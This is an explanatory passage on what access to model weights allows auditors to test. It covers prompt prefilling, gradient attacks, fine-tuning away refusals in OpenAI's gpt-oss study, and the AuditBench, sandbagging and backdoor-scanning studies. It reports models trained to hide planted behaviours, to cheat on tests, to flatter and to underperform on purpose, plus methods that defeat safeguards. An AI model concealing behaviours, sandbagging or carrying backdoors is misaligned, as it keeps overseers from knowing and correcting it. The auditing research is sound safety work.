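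The missing margin of error depends on how similar the outcomes of the three attempts at each task are. If all three always had the same outcome, the sample would effectively be 25 tasks, and the 95 per cent margin on the 13-point gap would be about 18 points. If the attempts were independent, the sample would effectively be 75 tasks, and the margin would be about 10 points. A reader therefore can't be sure from the published averages that GPT-6 Astra would beat GLM 5.3 on a new set of tasks, although a paired comparison might settle the question. The 39-point gap between Astra and the much smaller Qwen model is too large to be luck under either assumption.

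In the guessing test, before either model had seen any data, Astra scored 24 points higher than GLM 5.3. Seeing the data then raised GLM 5.3's score by 55 points and Astra's by 44. These results suggest that some of Astra's lead came from what it already knew or could infer from the question. GLM 5.3's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better analyst, because Astra had less room to improve.

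The results cover eight particular models, and two of the open ones beat GPT-6 Luna. They do not support the idea that closing a model's weights makes it better. The researchers ranked the models by judging their answers, so they did not need access to any model's weights.

### Better than the baseline, but good enough?

Even a fair comparison shows only how well a model performs relative to others. In tests that The Decoder reported in April 2025, the website Fiction.live asked models about stories of up to 120,000 tokens, where they had to follow events and keep track of which characters knew what. At that length, Llama 4 Maverick answered 28.1 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 4 Scout 15.6 per cent. Maverick did better than Scout but still got more than seven in ten questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of both at 90.6 per cent, but a law firm that needed every clause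 of a contract might still find an error rate of nearly one in ten too high.

To decide whether a model is adequate, someone has to specify what the job is, how often the model may fail, and what happens when it does, none of which a ranking provides. A hospital might accept a model that misses one finding in 20 if a doctor checks every result, but reject it if nobody does. Li and colleagues warn that a passing answer in their test does not show that the model prepared the data properly or chose a sound method, because a wrong analysis can produce the right number.

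The same applies to safety. If one model helps with 2 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test and another helps with 4 per cent, the first is safer on that test, but whether 2 per cent is tolerable depends on how many people will make such requests and how much harm a single answer could do.

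## Tests that need the weights

Hosted services were enough to confirm the scores that Epoch AI retested, so the case for open weights has to rest partly on its third premise, that weights allow tests which a model's replies alone do not. Many such tests exist, but results since 2025 have been mixed on how much more they find than well-chosen questions to the model do.

### Techniques by level of access

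Casper and colleagues set out which techniques each level of access allows. In shortened form, their list is:

| Technique | What it uses | Lowest access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | Replies | Black-box |
| Attempts to cause failures by hand, by trial and error, or with prompts that broke another model | Replies | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Probabilities | Grey-box |
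| Attacks guided by gradients | Gradients | De facto white-box |
| Attacks on internal activity | Weights and activations | De facto white-box |
| Study of internal mechanisms | Weights and activations | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Further training | De facto white-box |
| Review of methods, data and source code | The developer's records | Outside-the-box |

The table is a stronger argument for access to the weights than for publishing them, because every technique that needs the weights is possible with de facto white-box access, which a developer can grant privately.

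The table oversimplifies fine-tuning. Some hosted services offer it for closed models, but the provider decides which training methods to allow and can reject the customer's examples.

### Exact probabilities for any text

A language model gives the probability of a whole reply one token at a time. In logarithms, the calculation is a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + log P(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + … + log P(y<sub>n</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n−1</sub>)

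Here x is the prompt and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the reply. Someone with the weights can compute this sum for any reply, including one the model would hardly ever produce. A hosted service that returns probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens leaves out most of those needed to compute the sum for an unlikely reply.

One use of the weights is to measure rare failures. Suppose a model answers a question with a particular dangerous sentence once in 100,000 times. A tester who can only collect replies would need about 300,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the sentence at least once. A tester with the weights can calculate the sentence's probability in a single pass through the model. Failures this rare matter in a popular product, because the sentence would appear about 100 times a day if users asked the question ten million times a day.

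The result covers only that exact wording. A model can generate the same dangerous content in many other wordings, each with its own probability, so the calculation gives a minimum for how often the content would appear.

### Control of the text format

A chat service itself adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and its customers usually control only what goes between them. A tester with the weights controls the entire text, markers included, and can use at least three techniques that ordinary chat does not allow:

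- Prefilling: the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there.
- User-turn sampling: the tester stops after the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model writes the user's message.
- Text completion: the tester leaves out the markers, and the model simply continues a piece of text.

These techniques can reveal things a model has learned not to say when it replies as an assistant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in models and tried to find them. One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent that could only chat with these models rarely discovered it. With user-turn sampling, the models produced messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated staff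 from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### Gradients for finding failures

Testers can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail. The tester picks an output that the model should never give, calculates which changes to the prompt would most raise that output's probability, makes one of them, and repeats. This works very well on images, because pixels can change by small amounts. With text, the software has to replace whole words, so it uses gradients to shortlist replacements and then tries them out.

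According to Casper and colleagues, the resulting prompts often look like gibberish to people. Human testers, or programs that write natural sentences, would be very unlikely to find them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks that researchers had found with gradients on an open model. Published weights can therefore help test closed models too, although a closed model that resists an attack developed on an open model may still be vulnerable to one designed for it.

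A tester can also use gradients to change the activations inside the model, which can vary by any amount. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes some failures, such as backdoors, easier to find, and that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence. A failure under such an attack is harder to interpret, because it may come from activations that no real prompt could produce.

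### Reading and altering internal activity

A model's replies can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues suggest that internal activity can sometimes provide the missing evidence. Their example is a model that might pander to users' politics. An auditor could train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether a user has described themselves as conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

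This evidence depends on the quality of the probe, since a better one might succeed. The probe is also unlikely to fail in practice, because a capable model will usually encode what a user has just written. The auditor would then know that the model could pander, but not whether it does.

Changing a model's activations, rather than only reading them, helps show which ones cause a behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations down into thousands of simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the sequence from prompts without it almost perfectly, but did not always control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change. An auditor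 who had only read the activations might have concluded that the first group of features caused it.

### Fine-tuning and dormant abilities

A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's training to refuse. This is a serious safety problem, but it also lets testers fine-tune a private copy until it stops refusing and then measure what it can do.

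Fine-tuning tests are most informative for models with public weights, because anyone can download and fine-tune these models. For a closed model, the tests show what could happen if someone stole the weights or the company's filters and refusals failed.

### What the base model adds

If a finished model fails a test, the weights alone may not reveal whether pre-training never taught it the skill or later training suppressed it. A tester who also has the base model can run the test on both. Base models only continue text, so the tester either includes a few solved examples in the prompt or fine-tunes both models briefly on the same demonstrations. There are four possible results:

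| Base model | Finished model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Pre-training taught the skill, and later training left it in place |
| Succeeds | Fails | Later training suppressed the skill |
| Fails | Succeeds | Later training taught the skill, or made it easier to bring out |
| Fails | Fails | The model never learned the skill, or the test failed to bring it out |

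The second row matters most for safety claims. A developer may say that its model is harmless because it lacks some dangerous knowledge. If the base model has that knowledge, the finished model probably still has it, and a little fine-tuning may bring it back. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can judge an attempted repair better if they have the weights from before and after it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

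OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the risks of gpt-oss before it released the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers of open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what it could do once somebody had removed the refusals.

The team simulated an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in cybersecurity and in biology, giving it a web browser for the biology training.

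On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. The released model's score therefore greatly understated the model's ability.

The main baseline was o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for high capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a rival open-weight model. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add slightly to the biological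 capabilities already available to the public, but would not advance them substantially.

The team also checked whether removing some biology text from gpt-oss's pre-training data had made the model less capable in biology. They compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about the same general ability but had seen roughly twice as much biological text. After the team trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well in biology, so the filtering had apparently achieved little. This would have been hard to see while refusals still affected the scores.

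### Is it really an upper bound?

The study by Wallace and colleagues shows a level of ability that somebody can reach, although they describe it as an estimate of the worst case. A cleverer attacker might go further. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so they may have fallen short of the maximum. The estimate also becomes outdated, because training methods improve and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

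The comparison with other open models has a different bias. OpenAI did not fine-tune its rivals' models in the same way as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could be made. This makes the additional risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, which is a safer error than making it look smaller.

Outsiders can repeat part of the study. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the refusals from gpt-oss, train it on public data and run the public tests. They can't use OpenAI's private data or training software, and OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which it never released to the public. In cybersecurity, it used the ordinary o3, which refused less than 1 per cent of the time, so outsiders could repeat that comparison while the model stayed online. The tests used a checkpoint from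 just before release, so the published model may differ slightly.

Outside researchers could refute OpenAI's conclusion much more easily than they could confirm it. If a university group fine-tuned gpt-oss and got much higher scores than OpenAI did, OpenAI's estimate would be too low. If the group got lower scores, it might have had less skill or funding. No outsider could run this test on a closed model without the company's help.

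### AuditBench: looking for hidden behaviour

The gpt-oss team knew which abilities it was looking for, but auditors often have to look for a problem without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* compares how well different tools help them do this. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

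Each behaviour was trained into four models, for 56 models in all. Two of the four learned it from example conversations, and two from documents that described it. All 56 were then trained, by either a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit to the behaviour.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model being audited, set that model's standing instructions and hold long conversations with it, and in 12 of them it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model in every configuration, or nearly 900 times per configuration.

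The tools fall into four groups:

- The three techniques for controlling the text format: prefilling, user-turn sampling and text completion.
- The same three techniques with a helper, a second AI model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.
- Petri, a program that had already held many test conversations with the model and supplied summaries of the 50 most suspicious.
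- Five tools that read or altered internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder. Another, the activation oracle, was a model trained to describe activations in plain English. A third, the logit lens, showed which words the model was leaning towards partway through its layers. The other two steered the model by adding numbers to its activations, one to push it towards honesty and the other towards the sort of reply that prefilling produces.

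The main results, averaged over all 56 models, were:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0 |
| User-turn sampling with a helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Any of the same three techniques without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because they only put text in and read text out. The five tools that used internal activity all did worse. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these five averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, they averaged nearly four points less than chat alone.

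Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws on AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and text completion and prefilling each raised it to 15 when the agent had a helper.

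### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. On one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

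Other tools produced misleading evidence. When the agent steered models towards honesty, their answers often included false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time on these. The poor results for internal tools are therefore partly due to the agent using them. A stronger agent or a human specialist might do better with the same information.

The averages also hide large differences between the models. Text completion with a helper found 86.6 per cent of behaviours in the easiest group. That technique suits models trained on documents, which tend to continue a plain text with more of the same material. In the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the tools averaged 22.2 per cent, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues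 suspect that real faults might be harder to find than theirs, because short training on a single behaviour tends to leave clear traces.

The benchmark is also lenient because the agent had ten guesses and every model had something to find. Since it included no normal models, the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag one.

### What AuditBench means for open weights

The third premise is about what a person can learn through the access that companies usually offer. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the ordinary chat condition in *AuditBench* as "similar to what is available through most LLM APIs", and the three best tools need more than that. The tester has to be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, have the model write as the user, or remove the chat format altogether. Anyone with the weights can do all of these, but a hosted service can withhold them. *AuditBench*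 does count against a literal reading of the premise, because the only output the best tools needed was the model's replies.

Open weights therefore helped in this experiment mostly because they were free of the service's restrictions. A company could offer the same freedom without releasing a model's weights, by accepting unformatted text.

Format control may not account for the whole improvement. The three techniques did no better than chat until the agent had a helper to write prompts in bulk, and no configuration gave it a similar helper for ordinary chat. Petri comes closest to one, but its default scenarios focused on high-stakes sabotage. Part of the rise from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent may therefore have come from asking many more questions, which customers of a hosted service can also do if they can afford it.

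Later work is more favourable to tests that need the weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of one model to have different known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made any of the copies describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a suspect model derived from the same original. With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best of the older tools that read internal activity. The lead is probably smaller than it looks, since a revised version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0 per cent for its own best tool.

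The adapter works less well on behaviours that were already in the original model. In a test of two such behaviours, the rates of correct descriptions fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. An auditor using this method therefore needs a starting model that does not already have the fault.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that five black-box methods never detected a model's narrow hidden loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served.

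### Finding concealed ability

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a dangerous model did this, its developer could release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether testers could detect sandbagging. The project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave five models to a team of three or four testers. Two of the models concealed some of their ability, but the testers did not know how many did.

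In the first phase the testers had 160 working hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probs on internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly judged all three honest models to be concealing ability, and missed one of the two that were. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

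Probes correctly flagged one of the concealing models but also raised false alarms, and the testers struggled to know when to trust the probes. Access to internal activity was therefore not enough for reliable detection.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both models that had concealed their ability. It was much less effective at identifying which models had done so, because it sometimes improved honest models too.

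Someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to decide whether it is sandbagging. They can fine-tune every model on a correct example before testing it and take the higher score, which Taylor and colleagues recommend as a precaution for now. The example must answer the same kind of question as the test, because training on other tasks did not work. The sandbagging models were also artificial, and the abilities of a model that began sandbagging on its own might be harder to restore.

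Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on the same two concealing models. The adapter described them as sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that were not sandbagging. The difference is a real signal, but an auditor relying on it would need many responses and a good estimate of the rate for models that are not sandbagging.

### Scanning for backdoors

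A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant one, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> forms, far too many to try.

Bullwinkel, Severi and other researchers at Microsoft built a scanner that reduces the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that the auditor has the model's files but knows nothing about the trigger or what it does. The scanner works in three main steps:

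1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations under different decoding settings. Models with backdoors often reproduce the examples that planted them, trigger included.
2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in these continuations.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and score how much it affects the model like a trigger.

The score in the last step combines three signs. With a trigger present, the model's reply differs greatly from its normal one. The rest of the prompt also pays little attention to the trigger, attention being the part of the calculation that determines how much each token influences the others. The third sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is:

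H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token that might come next, and p is each token's probability. If a trigger makes the model certain to produce one fixed sentence, H falls to almost zero.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model the team studied closely, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

The method requires controlling the text format, obtaining the probabilities and reading internal activity, so it is a good example of the third premise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method can't scan models available only through an API. It was effective and raised few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*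 (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the method rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models. A scan that finds no trigger therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of this in their own backdoored model. They instead take a second public model that the auditor believes to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for those where the activations differ most. These prompts may reveal the hidden behaviour, because the second model was trained to match only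 the suspect's normal behaviour.

In eight models with backdoors, prompts that contained the trigger stood out by between 7 and 205 standard deviations. A real auditor would not know the trigger and would have to notice prompts that only came close to it. These stood out far less, by less than one standard deviation in two of the eight models. The method did not require knowing what kind of behaviour to look for, and the researchers also used it to study political censorship in two Chinese models.

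Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for backdoor triggers without running the model. A statistical measure of the weights picked out one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested. The two models tested were very small, and Khilar describes a way an attacker who knows the method could still defeat it.

### Backdoors that weights cannot reveal

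*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and the training data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a common kind of attack can't achieve this degree of secrecy. The attacker only adds training examples, some with the trigger and some without, labelled according to a secret rule. If training on those examples can teach the model the rule, an auditor with a similar set of examples can use the same training to learn it. Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

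The result does not apply to an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the auditor has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, which the weights do not supply. Auditors would have to collect them by deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, or by investigating after someone had used the backdoor.

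## Checking training data and origins

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, and testers use these traces to check two kinds of claim. A developer may say that its training data did not include a benchmark's questions, or that it trained the model from scratch instead of starting from another company's. Published weights are good evidence about whether a model was built from another. They are much weaker evidence about training data, because they can sometimes expose a problem but can hardly ever rule one out.

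### Completing the question

A benchmark score should show how well a model solves unfamiliar problems. If the training data is contaminated with the benchmark's answers, the model can recite them instead, and readers can't tell the difference from the score alone. This can happen without dishonesty, because people post benchmark questions with worked solutions on GitHub and developers collect web pages by the billion.

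The simplest check is a completion test, in which the tester gives the model the first part of a benchmark question and sees whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* One question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40 per cent of the wording, which mentions neither 2<sup>24</sup> nor powers, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

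The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60 per cent of each question. AMC and AIME are American school mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
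| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions when shown only the first three-fifths of each question. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2 per cent correctly under the same condition.

The contrast between old and new questions is the strongest part of this evidence. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its training data can't have included the 2025 questions. If the model were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it would have guessed some of the new ones too. Some endings are easy to guess, however. When the team showed the three models 80 per cent of each LiveMathBench question, all of them completed 4 or 5 per cent of the questions, so it is useful to compare one model's result with another's.

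An exact completion still doesn't prove that a particular document was in the training data. Ken Liu and colleagues make this point in a 2025 paper, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. This uncertainty matters less for judging a benchmark score than for a copyright case, because a model that can recite the test has an unfair advantage wherever it got the text.

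### Rewards that should not have worked

The Qwen2.5 results also undermined several 2025 studies that reported large gains on MATH-500 from very little reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the model usually gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while the same training barely improved Llama.

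Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brought out its ability, or it might have memorised the answers. To test which was right, the team wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, and repeated the training on problems of 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

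They also suggest how random rewards could help. The training algorithm limits how far it will move a token's probability, to about 20 per cent either way. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so the algorithm never pushes it back down and random rewards raise it on balance. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so random rewards don't consistently raise or lower it. Memorised answers consist largely of tokens that are already very probable, so random rewards tend to make those answers more likely.

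The Qwen2.5 base models did much worse when testers wrapped the questions in a chat template, so part of the reported gain came simply from the models getting used to the template during training.

The new test used long sums instead of competition problems, so it changed the kind of task as well as removing the contamination. Later work makes the memory explanation more convincing. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with false rewards. On MATH-500, the model got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, got worse at both. The team traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons in those layers. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba, which had little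 to gain from this finding. The team also reports that the newer Qwen3-8B shows the same signs of memorisation.

Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math as contaminated too, because scores on it also jumped after training with false rewards. But the completion test found almost no sign of contamination. Either Yan and colleagues are wrong about Minerva Math or the test missed the contamination, and outsiders can't tell which without Alibaba's training data.

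Qwen2.5 learned the new arithmetic better than Llama did, so these findings don't make it a poor model. But results from Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 alone don't show that a training method works, and Wu and colleagues advise researchers to use fresh questions and several model families.

### What a hosted service allows

A completion test needs only the model's text output, so in principle it works through a hosted service. But the test on Qwen2.5 used raw text with no chat markers, which ordinary chat services don't allow. When a model receives half a question as a user's message, it may reply with a request for the rest instead of continuing the text. Reciting the question is still good evidence that it was in the training data, but failing to recite it is even weaker evidence than usual that it wasn't.

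Other tests use the probability that a model assigns to a text supplied by the tester. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has provided these probabilities since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired. Some services that host open-weight models do provide them, so a tester doesn't always need the hardware to run the model.

### Membership tests

A membership test tries to establish whether a given document was in the training data. It usually starts with the average log-probability the model assigns to the document's tokens. Training on a document raises this score, but a document full of stock phrases scores high even if the model never trained on it. Researchers try to correct for this by looking only at the least probable tokens, or by comparing the score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text or with the score from a reference model that never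 trained on the document.

Studies that test whether a document was in a model's training data usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Some early membership tests had misleadingly good results. The popular benchmark WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles written since the start of 2023 as non-training documents. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that a simple word-counting program could separate the two groups without access to a language model. It caught 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the newer ones, far better than the best membership test. The membership tests may have been detecting little more than the age of the writing.

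*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this by using models whose developers publish the training data, its order and intermediate checkpoints. It uses a checkpoint from partway through the first pass over the data, when the model has been trained on the text before that point but not on the text after it. Because the developer shuffled the data before training, the two groups of text don't otherwise differ. On Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

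Those tests used little compute. The best current estimate of what a stronger test can do comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then reran a late 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents swapped in. They compared the result with Ai2's own run of that stage, which was identical except for the swaps.

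Training on a new document once made its average token only about 2 per cent more probable. Without a reference model, the tests' AUC stayed within 0.07 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. With Ai2's run as the reference, the AUC rose to 0.767, but a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of documents outside the training data identified only 3.8 per cent of those in it. A refined score with separate thresholds for each type of source identified 31.4 per cent.

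At the lower figure, the test is unreliable for checking a single document. If 100 of 1,000 suspect documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about four of them and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so most of the flagged documents would be false positives. Outsiders also would not normally have a reference as good as this one.

Detection is easier when the training data repeats a document or when the tester checks many documents together. The test began to catch most of the scientific papers that the team inserted repeatedly at between four and eight copies. Repetition probably helps explain why MATH-500 showed up so clearly in Qwen2.5, since popular benchmarks appear all over the web. For a collection of documents, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on it, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The test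 needed 14 pairs with a reference that the tester had trained independently from the same recipe, and 87 with only the published checkpoint from before the stage.

A publisher with a large archive could test whether a model was trained on it, provided the publisher also had similar documents known not to be in the training data. It would need these for comparison because training on some scientific papers also raised the scores of papers the model had never seen. It would also need a reference model similar to the one being tested, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish the recipe or checkpoints that would supply one.

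### Paraphrased questions

Even a perfect test of whether an exact document was in the training data would miss a reworded copy of a benchmark question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3, covering 1 per cent of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, for passages similar in meaning to benchmark questions. They had an AI model judge whether learning from each passage would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems they checked from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

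Developers' standard filters look mainly for shared strings of text. When the team reproduced several of them, including those published for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 itself, no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the passages.

The MBPP figure is less worrying than it sounds. One of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, and any decent collection of Python code will include a function that does so, which models are meant to learn from. The fine-tuning experiments are more worrying. The team trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, mixed into other data at a realistic rate of 4 items in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In related experiments, gains of this kind mostly failed to carry over to similar benchmarks, so the models had improved more at the test than at reasoning. The team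 found no MuSR-like problems in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the result doesn't mean that Olmo's MuSR score is too high.

The same search also found that at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Ai2 used to report Olmo 3's performance, appeared word for word in one of Ai2's reinforcement-learning datasets. Ai2's staff had missed this, and outsiders could find it because they had the data too. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

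### Testing whether one model descends from another

Weights are much more informative about whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate random starting weights. The method relies on the fact that shuffling the thousands of hidden units in a layer doesn't change what the model computes, as long as their connections move with them. When two developers start from different random weights, there is no particular reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in the other. But if one developer fine-tunes the other's model, unit 5 stays recognisably the same.

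The test compares a layer of one model with the same layer of the other:

1. Match each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, using every unit once.
2. Check whether the matches preserve the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation.
3. Combine the results from all the layers into a single p-value, the probability of an agreement at least this strong if the models were independent.

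The correlation is:

r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its match. In a layer with four units, if each unit matches the one in the same position, every d is zero and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match units 3, 1, 4 and 2 respectively, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B. The p-values for the related pairs were too small for the computer to represent, and one of the related models had gone through another 750 billion tokens of training. The test also confirmed that a leaked Mistral model came from Llama 2 70B.

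Comparing the models' outputs did not work nearly as well. Code Llama's token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models, even though Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2. Answering the question requires the weights of both models, so outsiders cannot run the test on a closed model.

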